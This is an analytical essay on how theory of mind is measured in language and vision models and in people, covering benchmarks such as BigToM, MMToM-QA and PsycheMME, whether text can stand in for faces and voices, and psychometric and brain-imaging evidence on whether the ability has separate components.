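False-belief tasks only partly test the interpretation of actions. Byom and Mutlu classify them as tests of this ability, reasoning that the participant infers a character's belief from watching what she does. The child who hears about Maxi does learn that he put his chocolate in the cupboard and went out, but these actions matter mainly because they establish what he saw and what he missed. From this the child infers what Maxi believes, and then predicts where he will look.

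When Ana watches Ben try the bakery door, she reasons backward from his action to his belief. A backward version of Maxi's story would say that he came back wanting the chocolate and went straight to the refrigerator, but not whether he had seen his mother move it. The child would have to infer that he knew about the move.

Inferring mental states from actions and predicting actions from mental states both depend on the assumption that people act rationally. A child who didn't expect Maxi to look where he thinks the chocolate is couldn't predict where he will look. But the usual false-belief task doesn't require the child to explain an action that has already happened. This is awkward for the field because Hu and colleagues describe the basic ability that researchers have in mind as inferring mental states from observed actions, while the most famous test of it mostly requires predicting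 an action from a belief.

BigToM scores the two directions separately. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues introduced it in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write the parts of 200 stories, then combined each story's parts in 25 ways to make 5,000 test items. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. The forward questions state whether Noor saw the swap and ask what she believes or will do. The backward questions omit this, describe what she does next, and ask what she believes.

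These results are for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, without worked examples. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get about 25% of the pairs right.

| Question | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, to a belief | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Forward, to an action | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| Backward, to a belief | 86% | 53% | 40% |

GPT-4 was nearly perfect at inferring a person's beliefs from what she saw, but poor at the backward questions, which require inferring her beliefs from what she did. A single average would have hidden this difference. Most of the other models in the study did far worse than chance on the backward questions.

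The backward questions are also harder for people, who got 82% right when the belief was true and 72% when it was false. In one of them, a pearl diver called Mei believes that an oyster contains a pearl. An octopus opens the oyster, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives down to collect the oyster. The official answer is that she still believes there is a pearl inside, because otherwise she would have no reason to dive, but she might want the shell. An action usually fits several combinations of belief and desire, whereas someone who clearly saw a swap almost certainly knows about it. Some of the drop in GPT-4's score may therefore come from weaker evidence in the backward stories.

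Another result is harder to explain this way. In some versions of the backward stories, an added sentence stated what the character believed at the start. This raised GPT-4's score from 53% to 77% when the character still held that belief and it was now false, but lowered it from 86% to 62% when the character had learned the truth. The share of pairs it got right stayed at 40%. GPT-4 seems to have relied on the stated belief and given too little weight to what the character did afterwards.

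One worked example with step-by-step reasoning raised that share to 58% in the stories without the extra sentence. Gandhi and colleagues warn that copying the example's reasoning is enough to solve most of the items, so the improvement may not reflect better understanding. They also checked whether GPT-4 had benefited from writing its own test, but it did about as well on stories written by Claude 2. These models are long out of date, but the case for scoring the two directions separately doesn't depend on them.

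### Watching people at home

Other benchmarks use video, so the system has to see what someone does. In *MMToM-QA*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024) made 134 videos of people looking for things in simulated homes, with an average of 36 actions per video. The system also receives a written description of the rooms and actions. It answers 600 questions about what the person wants or believes by choosing the more likely of two statements.

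In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table, opens and closes a cabinet, and heads towards the other side of the room. According to the accompanying text, there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. The system must decide whether she wants the cupcake or a wine glass. She passed the glass without taking it, so she probably wants the cupcake. To work this out, the system needs both the video, which shows her passing the glass, and the text, which gives the cupcake's location.

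All the questions about beliefs require inferring what a person believes from their goals and actions. If Jennifer wants a cupcake and is about to open a cabinet, she probably thinks there is one inside, even if there isn't. If Charles wants salmon, has walked past the fridge and hasn't gone back to check it, he probably thinks there is none in there. People did well on the benchmark, while GPT-4 and the other models that Jin and colleagues tested made large, systematic errors.

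A system could answer all 300 belief questions correctly with just two rules. In 200 of the questions, the person is about to open a container, and the right answer is always that they think the object is inside. In the other 100, the person has passed a container without checking it, and the right answer is that they think the object isn't there. Both rules follow from the assumption of rational action, so using them wouldn't exactly be cheating, but a perfect score wouldn't show that the system could handle an action the rules don't cover. The questions about goals are more demanding. Some depend on a person closing a container without taking anything, and others on where the person could still go next.

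Actions become harder to interpret when they affect someone else. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to cases in which one character helps or hinders another who is trying to climb a hill or open a box. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around such cases, with 225 scenes and 900 questions.

In one scene, John asks Mary where the beer is. She says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have been helping him, or she may have been trying to mislead him and been wrong about where the beer was. Because her actions fit both explanations, the question specifies that she was trying to hinder him and asks where she is least likely to have thought the beer was. The answer is the coffee table. Other questions supply her beliefs and ask whether she was helping, or concern what one person thought the other wanted.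 Each scene is split between text and video so that neither is enough alone.

People answered nearly every question correctly, while GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the other systems were unreliable. But a question that states Mary's intention tests only part of what an observer has to do. In ordinary life, Ana would have to judge for herself whether Mary was the kind of person to send John to the wrong room.

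### Adding a planner to a language model

Both groups also built systems that combine a language model with explicit inverse planning. Jin and colleagues' system, BIP-ALM, first turns the video and text into a single symbolic description of where things are and what the person does. It then treats the two possible answers as hypotheses, and a language model that the researchers trained further on household activities estimates how likely the person's actions would be under each one. The system compares these estimates using Bayes' rule.

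The language model therefore only has to reason forward, about what someone with a certain goal and belief would do, and the formula handles the backward step. This makes sense because GPT-4 was much better at forward questions in BigToM. BIP-ALM clearly outperformed the general models on the benchmark. LIMP, the system from Shi and colleagues, can also deal with two people who reason about each other, works with any language model, and doesn't need hand-designed symbols. It did better than both BIP-ALM and the general models on MuMA-ToM.

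These results are promising but don't show that the systems would understand real households equally well. Both benchmarks use simulated people with known goals, and in MuMA-ToM planning software helps choose their actions. This gives an inverse planner an advantage, because it assumes that people choose actions to reach their goals, and the simulation is designed to make that true. Simulated people probably don't forget why they came into the kitchen, as the man in Baron-Cohen's example may have done. The scores also measure the combined systems, so they don't show how well a language model would do alone.

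*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) reports that small language models quickly lost accuracy on household planning tasks as the number of steps grew. Longer reasoning before answering didn't prevent this, and only large models such as Llama 3.1 405B stayed accurate. The paper proposes a system that breaks the problem into small Bayesian updates, one for each change in the scene, the person's belief or the likelihood of the next action. The system uses language models with up to 405 billion parameters.

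*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) points out that a neural network may solve theory-of-mind tasks by shortcuts. This is another reason to keep the planning explicit, since shortcuts are easier to check for when each step of the calculation can be inspected. The language model could still use a shortcut when it estimates how likely an action is.

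### One action, several motives

MultivationBench, by Chung and colleagues, is among the newest tests of this component. Its picture stories contain 4,023 actions, such as the woman reaching for her phone at dinner. For each action, the model has to choose the motives based on what has happened so far.

None of the eight models did well. Phi-4-multimodal, a small open model, chose exactly the right set of motives most often, but only 39% of the time. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

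If a model revises its interpretation as evidence comes in, a longer story should help it identify motives. Gemini-3-Flash chose the exact set of motives 32% of the time in stories of up to five pictures, 38% in stories of six to nine, and 37% in longer ones. Other models also improved at first, then levelled off. The extra evidence may not have helped them, or the difficulty of tracking a long story may have offset the benefit.

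These questions also differ from the ones about trucks and cupcakes. The student's route revealed what he wanted because he would have gone a different way if he had a different favourite. Reaching for a phone, by contrast, is equally useful for satisfying curiosity and for looking at family pictures. When two motives make an action equally likely, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so the observer has to choose between them using other knowledge about the woman and the dinner. A model that gets such a question wrong may have interpreted the action as well as possible but misunderstood the rest of the story.

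## The argument for component tests, and what text can carry

Suppose a system scores 95% on a test of shared world knowledge, 60% on a test of social cues and 80% on a test of interpreting actions. A developer might take these figures as a profile of the system's theory of mind and start work on how it handles faces. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. In people, theory of mind has components that can vary separately.
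2. A tester can put each component to a system without the test doing the work for it.
3. A passing score means the same in a model as in a person.
4. Success on the tests carries over to interaction.

The argument needs all four premises, so strong evidence for one can't make up for the failure of another. If the components don't vary separately in people, the three scores may all measure one ability. If the test supplies what a component would otherwise have to work out, a system can score well on that component without using it. A model that passes in a different way from people may fail where a person with the same score would not, and a system that is good only at tests may be little help to the people who talk to it.

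Whether a test measures what it is meant to measure is the easiest of these questions to answer, because much of the evidence is in the test items.

### One glance in three forms

Ana is sitting opposite Ben in a café, with a slice of cake to her left and a clock on the wall to her right. Her head faces Ben, but her eyes have moved to the left. To test whether a system can work out what Ana wants, a tester could show it a photograph of this moment. The tester could also write a physical description, "Her head faces Ben and her eyes point left", and add where the cake and the clock are, or simply write, "She glances at the cake."

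| Step | Photograph | "Her eyes point left" | "She glances at the cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the direction of her eyes | Left to the system | Given | Given |
| Find what lies in that direction | Left to the system | Left to the system | Given |
| Decide that she is attending to it | Left to the system | Left to the system | Given |
| Work out why she is looking at it | Left to the system | Left to the system | Left to the system |

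A system given the physical description still has to combine the direction of Ana's glance with the positions of the objects, and it has to know whose left is meant. In a photograph taken from Ben's chair, the cake on Ana's left appears on the right. The sentence "She glances at the cake" removes both steps. If the text says she "looks longingly at the cake", the system needs only to know what "longingly" means.

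Both sentences describe cues, but a model's score on one is poor evidence of how it would do on the other, and neither score is evidence of how it would do on the photograph. A model that follows the head instead of the eyes, as several vision-language models do, would answer that Ana was looking at Ben in the photograph, but could still answer every question about the described glance correctly.

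A writer who describes a cue also chooses which cue to describe. The photograph shows Ana's hand on her cup, her crossed ankles and a man by the door, but the sentence mentions only the glance. A reader can assume the writer mentioned it for a reason.

The same thing happens with actions. "Ben tries the bakery door" includes a goal, whereas "Ben takes hold of the handle and pulls, and the door stays shut" leaves the reader to infer one. Writing that a triangle was chasing a circle would tell the reader what Heider and Simmel's viewers had to infer from the film.

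### Seeing a cue and knowing what it means

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested these steps separately in *Mind the Motions*. They first gave models the name of a cue, such as "arm crossing", and asked them to choose its meaning from four options. The official answers came from Joe Navarro's dictionary of body language, which covers 407 cues. The models did about as well as people, and the best did better than the psychologists in the study. This shows that the models knew what people write about body language, but it doesn't establish whether crossed arms really are a sign of insecurity.

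Lee and colleagues then showed the models four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows and asked whether a particular cue appeared in each. Experts were right 89% of the time and GPT-4o only 45%. A small model, InternVL3-2B, got 96%, apparently by nearly always answering yes, which could work only if nearly all the cues did appear. The scores therefore depend heavily on how readily a model answers yes, and the gap between GPT-4o and the experts may not reflect a large difference in perception. In a fairer version with four cues to choose from, the models got between 59% and 68%, but there is no human score for comparison.

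In another task, the models received the clip, the dialogue and the name of the cue, and had to say what the person was thinking or feeling. Some cues, such as someone sitting forward, were conspicuous but meant nothing in particular, and the right answer was to say so.

| | Meaningful cues | Meaningless cues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76% | 86% |
| Non-experts | 63% | 73% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 65% | 51% |
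| GPT-4o | 65% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 30% |

With meaningful cues, all three models did as well as the non-experts. They did much worse with meaningless cues, which people found easier. A system that found meaning in every cue would seldom be wrong about a written story, because writers rarely mention a gesture that has no significance. These models are old, and newer ones may be better at both tasks, but a text test made up only of meaningful cues couldn't show whether they had improved on meaningless ones.

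### A benchmark that names all three components

In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine language models on personality, values, emotion, theory of mind and motivation. They list Byom and Mutlu's three components of theory of mind, then use three kinds of test for it, all in text.

The first is the false-belief task, in two sets of 20 stories. In one set, a container holds something unexpected. For example, Mark sees a bottle labelled "wine" that is full of beer, and he reads the label without looking inside. The model has to predict what Mark will tell a friend he has found, and then what he will see when he opens the bottle. The stories in the other set are like Maxi's. In one story, Cecilia's daughter moves saffron from a drawer to a cupboard while Cecilia is on the phone. The model has to predict where Cecilia will look, and then identify where the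 saffron really is.

A model scores on a story only if it gets both questions right. As in BigToM, guessing would get about a quarter of the pairs right. A model that always named the true contents or location would pass none of the stories. The paired questions work less well against a model that assumes people in stories are always mistaken. It would fail the bottle story, because it would expect Mark to see wine when he looked inside, but it would pass the saffron story, where the second question is about the packet's location. The psychologist Michal Kosinski, who wrote the stories, also wrote matching versions in which the character knows the truth, and the model would fail those.

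The other two tests, a set of Strange Stories and the Imposing Memory task, come from van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. The Imposing Memory task asks about beliefs embedded in other beliefs. In one story, Sam asks Helen where he can buy stamps, and she sends him to a shop that has moved. The model has to judge, for example, whether Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where the shop was. Van Duijn and colleagues had also asked questions that required only remembering several facts from the story. Li and colleagues kept only the questions about mental states, so we can't tell from their scores whether a model that failed had lost track of the characters' mental states or just of the facts of the story.

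In Byom and Mutlu's scheme, the Strange Stories test shared world knowledge, the false-belief stories test the interpretation of actions, and the Imposing Memory task draws on both. None of the three requires a model to perceive a face, a gaze or a voice. The closest example is in the stamp story, when Sam's friend Pete remarks, "You don't sound so happy." Pete has already interpreted Sam's voice, and Sam then explains that he is annoyed. Li and colleagues don't claim to have a separate test for each component, but a reader who sees three components followed by three tests could easily think they do.

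### Scores and reliability checks

These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Unexpected contents | Moved object | Strange Stories | Imposing Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Llama3-70b | 100% | 85% | 100% | 88.9% |
| GLM4 | 100% | 50% | 96.5% | 88.9% |
| ChatGPT | 17.5% | 17.5% | 89.5% | 61.1% |
| Mistral-7b | 40% | 5% | 89.5% | 55.6% |

The difference between ChatGPT's scores on the Strange Stories and the false-belief stories could come from the format of the tests as much as from the component each one tests. In the Strange Stories, a model explained a remark in its own words and could earn partial credit. In the false-belief stories, it had to choose between two options twice and earned nothing if either choice was wrong. The scores are therefore not enough to conclude that ChatGPT had the world knowledge to understand people's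 remarks but couldn't interpret their actions.

GLM4 got every story about unexpected contents right but only half of those about moved objects, though both sets test false beliefs and are scored the same way. If scores can differ this much within one component, a difference in scores between two components doesn't show that the components caused it.

Li and colleagues ran several checks of reliability. They reversed the order of the two answers, swapped the label and the contents of the containers, and changed the names and genders of the characters in the Imposing Memory stories. For each change they calculated a match rate, the share of items on which a model was either right both times or wrong both times. Mistral-7b's match rate on unexpected contents was only 0.40 when the order of the answers was reversed, so its score there means little. Its match rate on moved objects was 1.00 because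 it was consistently wrong, passing just 5% of the stories.

Two language models, GPT-4 and Llama3-70b, graded answers to the Strange Stories by comparing each one with a reference answer. Their agreement was at least 86% for every model tested. They also graded their own answers, and both got full marks. The reference answers probably left little room for bias towards their own answers, but human graders would have removed that doubt.

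All of these checks concern reliability. A benchmark could pass every one of them and still contain no test of social cues.

### Seven stories or eleven?

The overview of the benchmark lists 11 Strange Stories, while the detailed description mentions seven kinds of story, from lies to double bluffs. The scores show that seven is the correct number. Each of the two graders gave 0, 1 or 2 points per story, so the maximum for seven stories is 28 points. A total of 27 is an average of 1.93 out of 2, or 96.5%. Similarly, 25 points give 89.5% and 24 give 85.5%. Apart from perfect scores, these are the only scores in the results. With 11 stories the maximum would be 44, and no whole number of points gives any of the three percentages. The figures for agreement between the graders, such as 92.86%, also fit seven stories and not 11.

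The number matters because a perfect score on a short test is weak evidence. Suppose a model would get a proportion *p* of all such stories right. Its chance of getting seven out of seven is *p*⁷. A standard two-sided 95% confidence interval excludes values of *p* that would make a perfect score less than 2.5% likely:

*p*⁷ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.59

GPT-4's score of 100% is therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as about 59%. With 11 stories, the lower bound would be about 72%.

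Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the stories as a random sample of similar items, when each is of a different kind. One story uses a double bluff, in which a character tells the truth and expects others to take it for a lie. A model that could never understand double bluffs would fail only one story in seven and could still score about 86%. Several of the weaker models, including ChatGPT, did have trouble with that story.

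The false-belief scores have a similar puzzle. GPT-4 can't have scored 97.5% on one pass through 20 stories, since that would be 19.5 correct answers. But it would score 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, if it went through the set twice, once with the answers in each order, and made one error. The check on answer order found one mismatch for GPT-4 on that set, which fits this explanation. The 40 trials would then contain only 20 different stories, and the second pass would add little evidence about how GPT-4 would do on new ones.

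The Imposing Memory scores are consistent with the 18 items mentioned in the overview, but not with the nine questions in the detailed description. ChatGPT's score of 61.1% is 11 out of 18, but would be five and a half out of nine.

### Hints in the wording

A story can also help a model by stating too much. In one Strange Story, an army captures an enemy soldier and asks him where his side's tanks are. He truthfully says they are in the mountains, expecting his captors to disbelieve him and search by the sea. The original text states that the captors know he will lie, which is half of the explanation for his answer.

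For *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026) took 34 stories, eight about mental states and the rest about animals or physical events. They removed cues that could help readers, namely repeated clues, explicit mentions of mental states, and words that mark cause and effect. They gave every version to five language models and one version to each of 30 university students.

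Removing the hints lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and three small models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3. The small models' scores fell significantly more than the students' did. Neither the students' scores nor GPT-4o's fell significantly. Babarczy and colleagues also made versions with two irrelevant facts added, for instance that the prisoner had a concussion. These facts distracted the students but didn't significantly lower GPT-4o's scores.

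The smaller models had therefore relied partly on hints in the wording. The analysis combined all the kinds of story, so it doesn't show how much of this help concerned minds in particular. GPT-4o's result is encouraging for tests of shared world knowledge, because it shows that a capable model can find the answer even when the text omits the hints.

Text can also make a test harder than it should be. In some altered false-belief stories, the container is transparent, so the character can see what is inside, and models often overlook this. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, and reports that spelling out what the transparency implies removes many of the errors. This explanation makes the test fairer if it is meant to measure reasoning about beliefs, but gives away the answer if it is meant to measure world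 knowledge.

### Is text a fair medium?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, still describe two text tests, false-belief tasks and the Strange Stories, as the foundational tests of theory of mind in language models. Defenders of text tests point out that people read minds in text all the time, which is a good reply to the complaint that text leaves out faces and voices. Someone reading a novel can tell that a character is jealous before the character knows it, and friends quarrel and make up by text message. Blind people understand others without seeing their faces. Van Duijn and colleagues add that language and theory of mind are closely linked in children's development. They found that models trained to follow instructions did far better than models trained only to predict text, and suggest that instruction training rewards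 communication that takes the other person into account.

The reply refutes the view that text tests can't measure theory of mind at all, but it doesn't show that they can measure every component. A person who understands the glances described in a novel has usually shown in daily life that she can also see real ones, but a text-only model can't show this.

Text has some social cues of its own. If Ana usually answers Ben's invitations with "Yes!! See you at 8 x" and today she writes "Fine.", he may notice the full stop and the missing kiss and suspect that something is wrong, without anyone describing these cues to him. A tester could show a model both messages and ask how Ana feels, which would test the perception of a social cue entirely in text. Adding "Ana replied curtly" would describe the cue to the model instead of leaving the model to notice it.

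A test made of sentences like "she glances at the cake" measures whether a system can interpret described cues, and it is fair if its results are reported as such. Many products need only that ability, because their users communicate by typing.

### What each medium can test

| | Text | Still images | Sound and video | Live exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared world knowledge | Norms and relationships, if the text doesn't state the answer | Recognising a setting and what is normal there | How people treat each other over time | Common ground between the system and its partner |
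| Social cues | The meaning of described cues, and the perception of written ones | Gaze, facial expression and posture | Tone of voice, movement and timing | Noticing a cue in time to respond |
| Interpretation of actions | Inferring goals and beliefs from actions described without their purpose | Very little, since one picture shows one moment | Picking out the actions as well as explaining them | Interpreting what a partner does in response to the system |

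Live exchange can also take place in text, as it did when people and GPT-4.1 solved puzzles together by chat. Live exchange is distinctive because the other person reacts to what the system does.

Text is often the best medium for shared world knowledge, because a photograph rarely shows that two people are co-workers or that one of them has just lost a promotion. A tester can also vary the knowledge and see whether the answers change. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 40 questions that depended on earlier exchanges or a person's preferences. Qwen3.5-9B got 82.5% right with the relevant history, 42.5% with no history and 45% with the wrong history. The model used the relevant history, but it could also get many answers right without it.

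Social cues need images or sound, but adding them to a test doesn't guarantee that the system uses them. The 1,000 questions in PsycheMME concern video recordings of social situations. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got 86% right, and people got 85% on a sample of the questions. On the face of it, the model could read people as well as people can. But Hu, Dong and colleagues also gave two smaller models less and less of the evidence:

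| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniCPM-V4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question, pictures and speech | 77% | 70% |
| Question and pictures | 73% | 66% |
| Question and transcript | 67% | 60% |
| Question only | 64% | 57% |

Qwen3.5-9B could answer almost two-thirds of the questions without seeing or hearing anyone. Its overall score mostly measures how well it can guess what people in such situations tend to feel and need. Questions about who was speaking, looking or gesturing did depend on the recordings, and removing the video lowered the two models' scores on them by 31 and 45 percentage points. A benchmark that reported results only for those questions would be a much better test of perception.

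Recordings of speech have the same weakness, because the words often reveal the feeling. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) describes a test in which three audio models were given the same sentences spoken in seven styles. One, Chroma, labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven, including when the speaker was whispering or laughing. Chroma and Qwen2-Audio identified the style only 23% and 20% of the time, little better than the 14% expected from guessing, while Qwen2.5-Omni did so 54% of the time. When a sentence named an emotion, as in "Happy reading!", all three models ignored the voice.

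Removing the words from a recording doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) reports that models tended to answer "neutral" even when a recording contained no words. Wordless recordings at least reveal this failure, but a test in which people always say sad things sadly would miss it, because a model could answer correctly from the words alone.

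Text can present most of the problem of interpreting actions. A tester could describe a map in words, give the student's route past the food trucks step by step, and leave the system to infer which truck he was hoping to find. The tester would have to avoid verbs such as "searches" and "checks", which reveal the purpose. Testing whether a system can pick out the actions from a stream of movement requires video. Chung and colleagues mention a recent benchmark based on mime, which is a promising choice because a mime's movements have to convey what words and props usually would.

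Only live exchange can test whether a system notices a cue in time and responds sensibly. PsycheMME comes close with questions about when to speak, wait or hold back. In the sample, people got 79% of these right and the best model got 67%. When the scoring also took account of the models' reasons, this was the hardest category for every model. But the models were judging recordings, so their answers could not affect the people in them.

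People also respond differently to live cues. Byom and Mutlu describe test materials ranging from drawings of faces to photographs, films and real encounters. In brain-imaging research they cite, a direct gaze produced a stronger response than an averted one when the other person was physically present, but not in photographs. Human scores on photographs may therefore be a poor guide to how people do face to face, and so a poor standard for an AI system that will interact with people in person.

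*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models in simulated encounters where they had to send nonverbal signals and act on them. Most failed to produce signals that pointed consistently in any direction, and models that received usable signals usually didn't act on them. Removing the visual input made almost no difference to one model and improved the signals of another. A system built for the task could both send signals and act on them, so the task was possible. A written test would not have revealed either failure, because it would have supplied every signal in words.

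## Whether the components are separate in people

A profile with three scores is useful only if someone can do well on one component and badly on another. People might apply a single ability to world knowledge, social cues and actions, just as those who read print well usually read handwriting well too. Dowker and Frye (2025) note in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II* that researchers still disagree about whether theory of mind is one thing.

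If the components are separate, people's scores on two tests of the same component should correlate, while their scores on tests of different components should correlate weakly, if at all. Brain damage should sometimes impair one component and spare another. Tasks that test different components should also activate different parts of the brain.

### Correlations between tests

Warnell and Redcay (2019), in *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, gave a range of theory-of-mind tests to preschoolers, older children and adults. Scores on every test varied widely, but in all three groups a high score on one test hardly predicted a high score on another. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, report that the adult correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.125. If all the tests measured a single ability, the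 correlations should have been higher. But correlations this weak are not evidence for Byom and Mutlu's three components over any other division.

Montgomery and colleagues collected their own data from 207 American students. They used the Strange Stories, a ten-item version of the eyes test, the Imposing Memory task and a task in which participants describe what two moving triangles are doing in a set of animations. As a fifth measure, participants rated their own ability. The correlations were again low, though higher than Warnell and Redcay's.

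Low correlations can also come from unreliable tests. If luck decides much of a person's score on each test, people's rankings will differ from one test to the next even if both measure the same ability. Researchers express reliability as a number from 0 to 1, roughly the share of the differences in scores that isn't due to chance. Two tests of exactly the same ability can be expected to correlate only this highly:

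highest expected correlation = √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

In this study, the reliabilities were 0.31 for the eyes test, 0.48 for the Strange Stories, 0.64 for the animations and 0.69 for the Imposing Memory task. Dividing each observed correlation by the highest one expected given the two tests' reliabilities gives an estimate of how closely the underlying abilities are related.

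| Pair of tests | Observed | Highest expected | Estimate for the abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories and Imposing Memory | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Animations and Imposing Memory | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Animations and Strange Stories | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Eyes test and Imposing Memory | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Eyes test and Strange Stories | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Eyes test and animations | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

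The tests' unreliability can't fully explain the low correlation between the eyes test and the Strange Stories. If both tests measured the same thing, their scores would correlate at 0.39. The observed correlation was 0.08, which, with about 195 people, is compatible with a true value between about −0.06 and 0.22. Dividing that range by 0.39 to correct for unreliability gives a correlation between the abilities themselves of anywhere from −0.16 to 0.57. These results rule out a single ability but don't show that there are several independent ones, because the abilities could be unrelated or fairly closely related.

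The pattern only partly fits Byom and Mutlu's scheme. The eyes test, which belongs under social cues, has the weakest links with the others. But the strongest link is between the Strange Stories, a test of world knowledge, and the Imposing Memory task, which mostly concerns beliefs about beliefs and so falls largely under interpreting actions. The animations also test how people interpret actions, yet they are no more strongly linked to the Imposing Memory task than to the Strange Stories. When Montgomery and colleagues looked for groups of tests that vary together, these three formed one group. The researchers suggest that all three require explaining what a character in a story does. Two of the three are also written stories, but the link between those two barely weakened, from 0.27 to 0.26, after the researchers controlled for vocabulary, executive function and social background.

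Tests that are too easy also lower correlations, because people's scores barely differ. *Cognitive and affective Theory of Mind in adolescence* describes a set of stories that tested simple beliefs and beliefs about beliefs. Almost everyone understood the simple beliefs, and scores on them correlated with scores on a picture test at 0.08, compared with 0.37 for beliefs about beliefs. This problem is common. Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2023), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, reviewed 75 tests and found that people averaged over 85% on at least part of 29 of them. Nobody had reported reliability data for 30 of the tests.

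Yeung and colleagues also collected 93 correlations between tests, taking the largest when a study reported several for the same two tests. They found that 63 were above 0.19. Taking the largest favors higher correlations, so this result is not clearly stronger than Warnell and Redcay's. A correlation of 0.19 is also small, since one score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other.

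A high correlation can also mislead. *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults* reports a study of 89 children and adults in which scores on the eyes test correlated at 0.42 with scores on the Strange Stories about mental states, and at 0.35 with scores on the control stories about physical events. Age may explain some of this, because the adults did better than the children on the eyes test. General intelligence may also explain some of it. Navarro (2022), in *What is theory of mind?*, cites evidence that theory-of-mind tests are related to tests of general cognitive ability. When two tests of one component correlate, researchers therefore still need to check whether both correlate equally well with a test that has nothing to do with minds.

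### Brain damage

A patient who fails false-belief stories but reads faces well may do so only because the stories are the harder task. If another patient reads faces badly but has no trouble with the stories, difficulty alone can't explain both cases. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

In 2009, Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues reported that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, had trouble working out what other people thought. Patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, farther to the side, had trouble recognising and sharing other people's feelings. The contrast between conduct disorder and dementia that Oakley and colleagues describe also suggests that these abilities are separate.

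These findings separate thoughts from feelings, but Byom and Mutlu divide theory of mind differently. Gaze, for instance, is a social cue that can reveal what someone knows as well as what she feels. Support for the three components would have to come from patients who could follow stories and read faces but couldn't tell from someone's route what he was looking for, and from others with the opposite problem.

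### Brain scans

Schurz, Radua and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a Hierarchical Model of Social Cognition*, combined 188 brain-imaging studies with 4,207 participants. They sorted the studies into eleven kinds of task, six from research on theory of mind and five from research on empathy, and made an average map of brain activity for each. They then grouped the kinds of task whose maps were most alike. Three groups fitted best:

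| Group | Kinds of task |
|---|---|
| Cognitive | False beliefs, judging someone's character, games of strategy |
| Intermediate | Animated shapes, cartoons about rational actions, emotions in a described situation, reasoning about emotions |
| Affective | The eyes test, watching someone in pain, watching emotions, sharing emotions or pain |

The cognitive and affective maps correlated at only 0.46, while the intermediate map correlated at 0.80 with the cognitive one and 0.76 with the affective one. Schurz and colleagues conclude that the intermediate tasks use both kinds of process at once.

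The groups do not match Byom and Mutlu's components. False-belief tasks and animated shapes both test the interpretation of actions, but they fall into different groups. The cartoons about rational actions come from the same line of research as Sarfati's comic strips, which Byom and Mutlu list under world knowledge, but the cartoons are in the same group as the animated shapes. As in the students' scores, the eyes test is separate from the stories. The position of the cartoons is uncertain because they often moved to the cognitive group when Schurz and colleagues repeated the analysis 5,000 times, each time leaving out one study of each kind.

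Each brain map also depends on what the participants did for comparison. With false-belief stories, the comparison was a story about an outdated photograph or map. With the eyes test, it was usually a similar photograph and a question about the person's sex or age. Because the brain maps are averages over many people, they can show that two tasks use different parts of the brain, but not that a person can be good at one and bad at the other. *The Social Connectome* describes an analysis of the main regions involved in social thinking, in which no region was tied to only one kind of task.

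Schurz and colleagues therefore also looked at test scores. In one large study of adults, skill at reasoning about beliefs was unrelated to skill at judging emotions, and other studies found no link between the eyes test and the Strange Stories in either children or adults. *Development and validation of the newly developed Preschool Theory of Mind Assessment* gives some further support to a division between thoughts and feelings. The answers of 205 children fitted these two dimensions on every item but one. But the designers wrote the items with the two dimensions in mind, so the result shows that a tester can measure them separately, not that they are the natural ones.

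### Other ways to divide theory of mind

Many researchers have proposed other divisions, and each would lead to different tests. In his 1995 book *Mindblindness*, Baron-Cohen described four modules, or specialised mental mechanisms. One detects goals in anything that moves by itself. Another detects eyes and works out what they are looking at. A third registers that oneself and another person are attending to the same thing, and the last represents beliefs and other mental states. A tester would check whether a system sees a goal in a moving triangle, can tell where eyes are pointing, notices shared attention, and can infer a belief. The modules build on one another, so a system that fails at shared attention should also have trouble inferring beliefs. A profile of three independent components would not predict this. None of the four modules deals with facial expressions, and Baron-Cohen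 added an emotion detector in 2005.

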